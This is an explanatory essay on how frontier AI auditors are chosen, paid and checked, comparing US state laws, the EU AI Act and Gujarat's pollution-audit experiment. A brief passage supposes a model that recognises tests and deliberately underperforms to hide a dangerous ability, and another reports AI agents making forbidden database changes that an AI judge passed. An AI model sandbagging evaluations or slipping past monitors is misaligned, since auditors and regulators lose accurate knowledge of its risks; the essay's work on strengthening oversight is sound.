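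In September 2026, Apollo Research called for developers to admit "embedded evaluators" with the same access as employees. It argued that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who can watch a model being built will probably find more. But they will also work alongside the people whose work they judge, and several studies of company audits found that audit quality fell the longer an auditor worked with the same client.

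### Commercial testers and government institutes

Specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break the safeguards on AI models, and conventional auditors check some developers' information security. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told the news site Axios that many evaluations look only at performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model writes software with security flaws. The article, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026), also notes that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to advertise new models.

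Government institutes don't need to charge fees. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluations often carry legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". It publishes more about its methods and findings than most governments do, though Brundage and colleagues describe what it publishes as limited. The institute also funds some private evaluation that no developer has commissioned, by donating to METR.

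| | METR | Apollo Research | Commercial testers | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who arranges the work | METR and the developer | The client and Apollo | The client | The institute and the developer |
| Who pays | Donors; developers give free model use | The client, with some support from donors and investors | The client | The British government |
| Who controls publication | METR, except for confidential details (2026 pilot) | Contract terms, mostly private | Contract terms, mostly private | The institute, which publishes part of its work |

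A developer can refuse to work with any of these evaluators again, because the evaluations are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. The researchers knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

METR refuses company money but has still been accused of bias. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

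The complaints about company ties mostly concern individuals' personal and job connections. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

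METR points out that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. The British institute has recruited from OpenAI and Google, which suggests that governments agree.

The spokesperson's answer covers the finished investigation, but a family connection to the board would matter more in any new inquiry into OpenAI. METR could handle it by giving the work to someone else. India's environmental audit rules exclude a project owner's relatives for a similar reason.

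Apollo and METR both have financial links to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, which made the grant to Apollo, was for years one of the movement's main funders, and METR's list of supporters includes Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which come from the same movement. Donors who fear AI might prefer to support evaluators who find it dangerous.

That would push evaluators towards alarm, while dependence on developers' goodwill would push them towards leniency. The evidence for the pressure towards leniency is better, because METR has described how the need for good relations affected its decisions. Curi's article gives no example of donors' beliefs distorting a finding. Those beliefs may have more influence on which subjects evaluators choose. An evaluator that worries about losing control of AI will study rogue deployments sooner than, for example, bad medical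 advice, so the public will learn more about the first risk even if every measurement is correct.

Other potential evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. They have the skill, but each would gain from a rival's bad result. Some observers also told Axios that such fierce competitors were unlikely to agree.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

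Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to become a profession, with common standards and someone to enforce them. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. They place the best current work at the first level and want the leading developers to reach the second soon, but don't think the top two are feasible yet.

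The proposal's 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo. Its lead author works at AVERI, a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Many of the authors therefore know evaluation work first-hand, and some of their organisations would benefit from more demand for it.

The first rule on fees is that payment must not depend on the result. The second is that no single client should supply a "material" share of an auditor's revenue. In other industries the ceiling is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be difficult to meet in AI. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them all the same would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% ceiling and at least seven to meet the 15% one.

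Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher ceiling on the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one developer. Auditors could lower that share by also serving smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work. Consulting for a developer they audit would create a new conflict, so the proposal calls for strict boundaries between auditing and consulting.

The proposed rules on shares are a compromise, because excluding everyone who owns shares in a frontier developer could leave too few auditors. Many of the best-qualified people own such shares, often because they used to work for the developer, and they may find it hard to sell them quickly while the company is privately owned. A lead auditor would not be allowed to directly own shares in the company under audit, but other team members could own them if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the company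 could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

A company might get round this by hiring a respectable lead auditor while a conflicted subcontractor does the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results. They also want public registers of auditors' financial ties, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop for auditors who will accept weak terms.

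They don't defend client payment as a good arrangement. They write that a fee independent of the result "alone is not sufficient", because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. They warn that competing for developers' contracts could reduce auditing to rubber-stamping, and they discuss several other ways to pay:

- Insurers could pay, since they want to know how likely they are to face a claim.
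- A regulator could run a fund, much like the central pool in Gujarat.
- Businesses that use AI in high-risk work could pay for audits of the models they rely on.
- The industry could pay a levy to an independent body.

Even so, they did not recommend a particular model, because they thought the evidence on the alternatives was too limited and did not know which would suit AI. They suggested that when clients do pay for audits, publishing the terms and following industry standards may improve quality. They wanted research on alternatives to begin urgently and to show progress by the end of 2026.

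There is probably also a practical reason. They expect audits to spread at first because customers, investors and insurers ask for them, and a voluntary system has no levy to draw on. Until a law creates one, donors and developers are the most likely to pay. Insurance is an uncertain source of funding because some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, which leaves them little reason to pay someone to measure that risk.

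The most important safeguard in the proposal is an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American companies. It would accredit AI auditors, set their standards, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of those who did poor work. One suggested way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which would amount to a backcheck. To make capture less likely, the body's board would include many people from outside AI and auditing, and several governments would appoint members.

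Critics doubt that safeguards can make up for the conflict of interest created when AI companies pay their evaluators. METR believes that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore thought that one safeguard, disclosing the conflict, could make an auditor's bias worse. Apollo would presumably answer that evaluators need a dependable income to grow and that donations can't provide enough of it.

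Others worry more about what auditors will be asked to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

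Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI and co-wrote the proposal, told Curi that the transparency measures companies had offered were good, but he did not think it was enough to rely on the companies' goodwill.

### Illinois: compulsory audits by an auditor the developer hires

Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to have an audit. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audit rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. The first audits are due in 2028.

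Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including following its own framework. The law lists topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides how much risk is too much, so a company with a weak framework could pass its audit.

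The same section of the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough compliance audit should also check the company's public statements.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law's definitions don't cover "financial interest", though the term must exclude the audit fee, which the law allows. The audit provisions don't cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one developer, limit how many years an auditor can serve, or restrict the developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. They require "demonstrated competence" but name no authority to approve auditors.

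The rules on access and reporting are stronger. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it, much as Brundage and colleagues recommended.

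The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the same version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and national security, and must describe and justify them. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to see some of them.

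The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement with Illinois and pay a fee. The state will already be collecting money from the companies it wants audited, but it leaves those companies to hire the auditors.

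The other states with frontier AI safety laws require less. California's earlier safety law and New York's RAISE Act only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### California and Virginia: deciding who may be an auditor

California has focused on the auditors. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed two bills, CIO Dive reported. One of them, Senate Bill 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems and models. It adds a chapter on them to the state's Government Code, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to certify such organisations, according to TNW. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes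 the framework as voluntary.

Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the measures it describes, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit in California without registering. A 2025 analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the bill, under which registered auditors could have no financial interest in the audited company apart from their pay, could not knowingly misrepresent anything important in a report, and had to keep their records for at least ten years. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version neither required audits nor specified how to do them.

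Illinois requires developers to have audits but does not license the auditors, whereas California certifies auditors but makes using them voluntary. A developer could satisfy both states by hiring a California-certified organisation for its Illinois audit, but it would still be choosing its own auditor.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. House Bill 797 required a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

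### Europe: a regulator that can send its own evaluators

In the European Union, the regulator can choose the evaluator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the maximum fine for one violation in Illinois.

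The Commission also set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June. According to TNW, the panel can formally warn the Commission about a risk from a particular model, which triggers the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. These arrangements don't settle who would pay for the computing time that a large evaluation needs. In METR's inquiry, the company under investigation provided it.

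These powers apply to particular cases and don't amount to a yearly audit. For routine checks, Europe relies on a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories are presumed to comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues report that the code requires independent outside evaluations, at least when the developer can find a qualified evaluator. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

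| | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody; they must show competence |
| California | Enacted; certification due by 2028 | A developer that wants an assessment | Not fixed by the state | The state, by certification and registration |
| Virginia | Study under way | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly a state agency |
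| EU, Commission evaluations | In force | The Commission | Partly unsettled | The Commission |

### Federal proposals and Anthropic's draft

The United States has no federal audit requirement for frontier developers. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys ideas from Congress, the executive branch and industry. Current proposals differ widely, according to CDT's companion article on getting such assessment right. Some would let outside organisations certify models, some would create one independent body to test them all, and others would have a government agency approve systems before release, or place evaluators inside the companies.

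The White House prefers the industry to police itself. An official told Curi that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". In September, OpenAI proposed a voluntary incident-reporting system that would use outside auditors to help with the more complex cases.

Anthropic drafted its own federal bill and circulated it privately in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

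Not requiring a licence would make it easier for new evaluators to start work, which matters when there are so few. It would also remove one of the main things an evaluator could lose by writing a false report. Even a strict evaluator might achieve little under this draft, because finding a serious but less immediate danger would not be enough to stop a release.

The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was not precise enough. Illinois law already lets developers comply with federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If Congress overrode the Illinois law, that condition would no longer protect the audits.

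## How far the pollution and car-inspection evidence applies to AI

The evidence from Gujarat and from car inspection reached the debate about AI auditing through *Outsider Oversight*. Raji and colleagues wrote it in 2022, before the current laws on frontier developers, and their AI examples are mostly hiring software, facial recognition and social media. They compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, such as toy testing and nursing-home inspection, by five features:

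- how the scheme picks its targets and sets the scope of the audit
- how independent the auditor is, including who chooses and pays it and whether auditors rotate
- what privileges the auditor has, such as access to confidential records and protection from lawsuits
- what training, accreditation and rules of conduct apply to auditors
- what happens after the audit, including whether the public sees the result

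Ten of the 13 are third-party schemes. Raji and colleagues report that in six of those ten, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. All six require auditors to be accredited, but only two require them to rotate. Governments have usually responded to the conflict of interest by vetting auditors without changing who hires them.

Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool of government money paid for them. Their summary leaves out that auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee and had their readings repeated, and the money was raised by the researchers who ran the experiment. The paper also cites the car studies to show that garages that sell other services pass more cars, and that drivers pick lenient garages, which leads to a race to the bottom. The New York study did find such an effect, but competition from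 nearby garages explained only a small part of the leniency.

Based on this evidence, Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. However, a fund alone does little to reduce the conflict of interest if the company still picks the auditor.

They considered lack of access an even greater weakness of AI auditing. Every scheme in their survey gave auditors some confidential information. By contrast, the auditor HireVue hired to examine its job-interview software reviewed the documents for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models.

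A favourable test result can mislead. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's photographs. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable, and warned that the five features may depend on one another, since access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

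### What AI has in common with factories and garages

Frontier developers choose their own evaluators, and will still do so when Illinois makes audits compulsory. They also bring repeat business, so an evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has much the same reason to please that developer as a Gujarat auditor had to please a plant. Brundage and colleagues add that critical findings can cause a backlash in the press, which gives developers a further reason to keep those findings private.

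The third similarity, harm to outsiders, is only partial. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers attend more to the police who buy it than to the people the police watch. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, its patients may never have dealt with the developer. But AI also harms its own users, for example through faulty code or false medical information. Business customers can notice many of these faults and switch suppliers, much as shareholders can punish a company for false accounts. The comparison with Gujarat is therefore strongest for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, where the victims have no say in which auditor the developer hires.

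### Standards and second measurements

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against fixed numerical limits, which AI doesn't have. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI lacks generally accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough. Developers' own safety frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and describe safeguards vaguely, so an auditor has few exact claims to check. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that it isn't even clear what an AI auditor should audit.

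The lack of a set limit for AI strengthens the case for taking the choice of auditor away from developers. Vague standards make deliberate leniency easier to defend and leave more room for the unconscious bias that psychologists found among accountants. But the lack of a limit also makes a result as large as Gujarat's less likely, because an auditor with nothing to gain still has to decide what counts as a failure. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent. An independent AI auditor would need similar training and a written standard to apply.

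A second reading in Gujarat could show that the first was wrong, but two tests of an AI system may disagree without showing which is right, or agree and both be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated requests from airline and shop customers. A second AI model then read each conversation and judged whether the agent had handled the request properly. When this judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the test's own scoring, which compared the final state of the database with the correct one.

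People who reviewed 120 of the conversations found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The judge passed at least ten of the 11. A simple rule-based check for forbidden database changes caught all 11. A stronger AI judge also caught them all when it was given the policy document, but it then failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

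This suggests that backchecks can work for AI where the question is one of fact. The simple rule worked because somebody had already decided which requests called for a change to the database. Such decisions are harder when the right behaviour depends on the situation. In tests that nine government bodies ran together, an agent passed if it refused a harmful request but failed if it refused a harmless one. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that testers may interpret the purpose of a task differently. The human reviewers could also see the AI judges' verdicts while making their own, so their reviews were not fully independent checks.

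A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Plants in Gujarat could clean up for the auditor's visit, but an unannounced backcheck could catch them. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms to hide a dangerous ability could fool both the auditor and the backchecker. These problems weaken the case for relying on backchecks, but not the case for assigning auditors, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can take advantage of the same uncertainty.

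### Few developers and few auditors

Each client is more valuable to an auditor that has few. In the earlier numerical example, the regulator had to catch about 3.3% of false reports to keep auditors honest. If an auditor's licence is worth five clients instead of 15, the required share rises to 10%. The higher requirement strengthens the case for reform, and matching half a dozen developers with auditors would take very little work.

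The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Strict rules on auditors' shareholdings and past jobs would leave even fewer people eligible. This weakens the case for copying Gujarat's system immediately.

The shortage also limits auditor shopping for now, since a developer with only three or four evaluators to choose from is less likely to find a lenient one. That may change as the market grows, and Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly. If developers still choose their auditors, each new one gives them another chance of finding a lenient one. Faveri and colleagues warned that AI audits could suffer a race to the bottom without clear rules.

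### Access, and models that keep changing

Plants in Gujarat risked a penalty if they filed no audit, but a frontier developer can usually refuse an outside evaluator without penalty, or let it in and show it very little. Paying the evaluator from a pool would not change this, which is a reason to give evaluators a legal right of access rather than rely on payment reform alone. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

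Developers also change their models and the software around them far more often than a factory replaces its boiler. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing its models again after major releases and incidents, and monitoring the fastest-changing features automatically. Experts have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

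Frequent changes to AI systems strengthen the case for independent funding, because an auditor that monitors a developer all year to keep up with them has more income to lose than one that visits three times. They can also complicate backchecks, since a second team that tests the public product a month later may be testing something different. But a developer can save an exact copy of a model. If it also saves the safeguards, settings and tools that it used with the model, the second team can test the same system. This could allow a closer comparison than any in Gujarat, where backchecks could not measure the same smoke as the original audit.

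### The Gujarat design with six developers

Suppose a country has six frontier developers, each releasing two major models a year, and eight organisations qualified to audit them. Each audit takes 160 person-months at $25,000 a month, or $4 million. These figures are illustrative, although 160 person-months is within the range that AI specialists gave Stein and colleagues for a critical model. Auditing all 12 models costs $48 million a year, and repeating a quarter of the work adds $12 million, for a total of $60 million.

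If the six developers together earn $60 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% of revenue covers the cost. A company earning $500 million pays $500,000. The money goes into a pool that pays auditors a fixed fee, so no developer can pay a lenient auditor more. But a developer that earns half the total revenue also supplies half the pool, and withholding its payment could leave too little to pay the auditors. The levy therefore has to be compulsory, and the pool needs a reserve. The pool also has to cover computing time. If auditors must run the model on the developer's computers, the developer could charge enough to use up the budget, so the law would have to fix the price or require free use.

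Suppose three of the eight organisations in the draw have a conflict of interest with a developer, because their staff hold its shares or recently worked there. If the other five are equally likely to be drawn, there is a one in five chance that the same one will audit both of the developer's models in a year. Being lenient in one audit would not improve an organisation's chance of getting the next. But if only two of the five can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, there is a one in two chance that the same one will do that work on both models. Separate draws for the lead auditor and the specialists would help, because a shortage in one field would not limit the choice in the others.

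The developer will probably want to reject auditors it considers insecure or too close to a rival. But if two of the five auditors are strict and the developer may reject two without giving a reason, it can remove both, so someone else should decide whether an objection is justified. The rules would also have to stop the developer from offering an auditor consulting work or buying its software, since either could reward leniency in place of the lost contract.

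The second team receives a saved copy of the whole system. After the first team files its report, the second team picks which tests to repeat. Suppose the first team reported dangerous answers in 20 of 1,000 attempts, or 2%. If the second team reruns 250 of those attempts, it should see about five dangerous answers, and as many as nine could easily be chance. Thirty would mean that the two teams had not measured the same thing, or that the first report was wrong.

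Rerunning the first team's tests shows whether it reported its results accurately, but not whether it looked hard enough, since a team could accurately report having tried only feeble attacks. The second team should therefore also spend some time on attacks of its own. If it finds a weakness that the first team missed, it may have been more skilled or luckier, so the miss is weaker evidence of leniency than a false reading was in Gujarat. Where auditors judge whether a company's safety argument is convincing, the two teams may disagree, and the regulator would learn more from reading both opinions than from averaging them.

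Who controls the second test also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three joint exercises by government AI institutes and records separately whether each institute had authority over the test's design, whether and how it ran the models, and what kind of access it had. A second team with no ties to the first team or the developer may still repeat their mistakes if it runs the first team's questions on the developer's computers.

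In Gujarat, the more accurate half of the auditors were paid more. With 12 AI audits a year shared among eight organisations, most would have only one or two scores a year, so a ranking would largely reward luck. A fixed bonus for every report that matches the repeated tests to within chance variation would be fairer. The bonus should apply only to tests with a factual answer, because on matters of judgement it would encourage auditors to guess what the team repeating the tests would think.

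Taking away a licence is a stronger threat, but the regulator may hesitate to use it. If it bans one of the two organisations that can test for biological weapons, the other gets all the work and nobody is left to check its results. The regulator could ban individuals instead, or have a public institute step in until a new auditor qualifies. The regulator would also need the power to punish developers, as Gujarat's board could punish plants.

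Finally, the bonus for matching results depends on the two teams making different mistakes. If both use the same AI model to judge the answers, their results may match because both repeat the model's mistakes, and the pool will still pay them the bonus.

### When the auditor uses the developer's model

Auditors already use AI because there is too much for people to read. METR, for example, used an OpenAI model when it investigated OpenAI's agents. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that independent payment is not enough if the auditor relies on the same technology as the company it checks.

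They would grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An audit would get a 3 on the first question if a regulator appointed and paid the auditor. It would still get 0 overall if the auditor used the auditee's model to read records that the auditee's AI had written about itself.

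A small calculation shows the effect of a shared model. Suppose the developer's checks and the auditor's checks each miss a fraction p of dangerous faults. Let ρ measure how closely their misses coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the developer and the auditor each miss one fault in ten, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Out of 1,000 faults, the developer misses 100. The table shows how many of those 100 the auditor catches.

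| Auditor's AI model | ρ | Faults both miss, out of 1,000 | Caught by the auditor, out of the developer's 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| From a different company | 0.43 | 49 | 51 |
| From the same family | 0.89 | 90 | 10 |

In all three rows the auditor is equally good on average, catching 900 of the 1,000 faults. But when the auditor uses the developer's own kind of model, the developer had already caught nearly all of those faults. Hiring more auditors who use that model would hardly help, because they would all miss most of the remaining faults.

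The middle row relies on a measurement from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine AI models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Kohli calculated that the panel provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

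Ghanem and Al-Bander worked backwards from that result to estimate how often auditors using different companies' models would miss the same faults. They call the estimate indicative, because judging sentences is different from auditing. Kohli also counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people often disagreed about these sentences. The figure for models from the same family is weaker still, because it depends on an assumption that 90% of such a model's misses have a shared cause, and nobody has measured that share.

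But the point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. *VibeCheck* (2026), a study of AI-written software tests, makes the same point about its own results. Several of the tools that reviewed the tests ran on the same model, so the researchers did not treat agreement among them as evidence that the reviews were correct.

Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude from their model that changing an auditor's technology matters much more than changing who employs the auditor. They compare an outside firm that uses the same family of model as the developer with an internal team that uses unrelated technology and records nobody can secretly alter. For the type of fault each is worst at detecting, the outside firm finds and reports about 9% of what the developer missed, and the internal team 52%.

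That comparison also assumes that the internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and the outside firm 90%. The Gujarat evidence is a reason to doubt that auditors with a conflict of interest report so many. Auditors paid by the plants there reported only about one in eight of the particulate failures that backchecks found. If the internal team reported faults at that rate, its 52% would fall to about 10%, hardly better than the outside firm. The Gujarat ratio is only a rough guide, because it includes readings that auditors never took. But it shows how the two problems multiply, since a shared model can keep an auditor from finding a fault and a conflict of interest can keep the auditor from reporting one.

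Ghanem and Al-Bander warn readers not to use their percentages as predictions for real audits. Their model leaves out false alarms and the faults that human auditors find on their own. It may also exaggerate the benefit of changing models, since some faults are hard for everybody to find. They cite a 1980s experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program failed together far more often than expected by chance.

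For the most important checks, they therefore prefer a fixed rule to another AI model. Such a rule can work well when the question is simple, as in Im's study, where it caught all 11 forbidden changes. They would also have auditors disclose the models and tools used, assume some overlap when either side refuses to say, and leave the final opinion to a named person.

The pool for the six developers could adopt these rules, but they would make it harder to run. An auditor checking one developer would need a model from another, and might have to send the first developer's confidential records to a competitor's computers. The auditor could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, if that model was good enough to analyze the records.
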